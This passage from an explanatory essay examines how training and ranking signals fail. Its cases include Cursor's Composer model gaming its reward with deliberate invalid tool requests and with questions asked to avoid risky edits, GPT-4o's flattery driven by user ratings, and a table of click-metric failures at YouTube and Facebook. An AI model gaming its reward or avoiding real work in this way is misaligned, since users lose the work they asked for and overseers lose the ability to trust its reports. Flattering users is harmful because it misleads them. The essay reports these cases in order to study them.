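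In another case from 2026, a deployed model learned to exploit gaps in its training signal. Cursor, which makes programming software, trains its Composer model on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success scores 1, a failure scores −1 and a discarded example counts as 0, an invalid request has a higher expected score than a real attempt whenever the chance of success is below one half. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

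Composer also learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, because it incurred no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor noticed that the model was editing less and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such exploits easier to catch, because real users complain when their work isn't done. That is plausible for code, since users can see whether it runs. The users in the GPT-4o trial who approved of the model's flattery gave no comparable warning.

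### What the dates leave out

In the 2026 cases, the Nerdy reward and Composer's rewards had flaws that the models learned to exploit during training. Neither case shows a sound signal that stopped working because the world had changed. Of the cases in the next table, only the two involving clicks resemble a broken link between a signal and its end, and even in those the ranking system helped to break the link.

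| Signal | End | Cause of failure | First evidence | Time to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks on YouTube | Videos worth watching | Misleading titles and thumbnails | Clicks without watching, 2011 | Suggestions changed in March 2012, search in October |
| Clicks on Facebook | Articles worth reading | Headlines that hid the subject | Survey and complaints, by August 2014 | More than two years, with a second fix in August 2016 |
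| Thumbs-up ratings of GPT-4o | Helpful, honest answers | Too much weight in training | Testers' unease before release | About five days from the start of release |
| Reward for Nerdy style | Playful answers for users who chose them | Reward favoured creature words | Complaints and word counts, November 2025 | About four months, longer for GPT-5.5 |
| Composer's scores for tool use | Completed programming tasks | Invalid requests escaped penalty | Not reported | Not reported |
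| Composer's scores for edits | Completed programming tasks | Questions escaped penalty | Fall in editing | Not reported |

For most of these cases, nobody published the date when the signal began to fail, so the detection delay is unknown. Even YouTube's correction has no single date, because YouTube announced the change to search as a continuation of its work on suggestions. The delay is known only for GPT-4o, where a release introduced the fault and OpenAI recognised it about three days later.

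The accounts of these failures also have no comparison group. OpenAI changed several things in one update and did not report results for a version with only the ratings added, so its explanation is still what it called an early assessment. YouTube made repeated adjustments while watch time was rising. A randomised test like Meta's can isolate the effect of a repair but doesn't show what caused the original fault.

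Companies wrote most of these accounts themselves, and only about faults that somebody had noticed. If half of all faults are noticed within a month and the other half never are, every published detection delay will be under a month.
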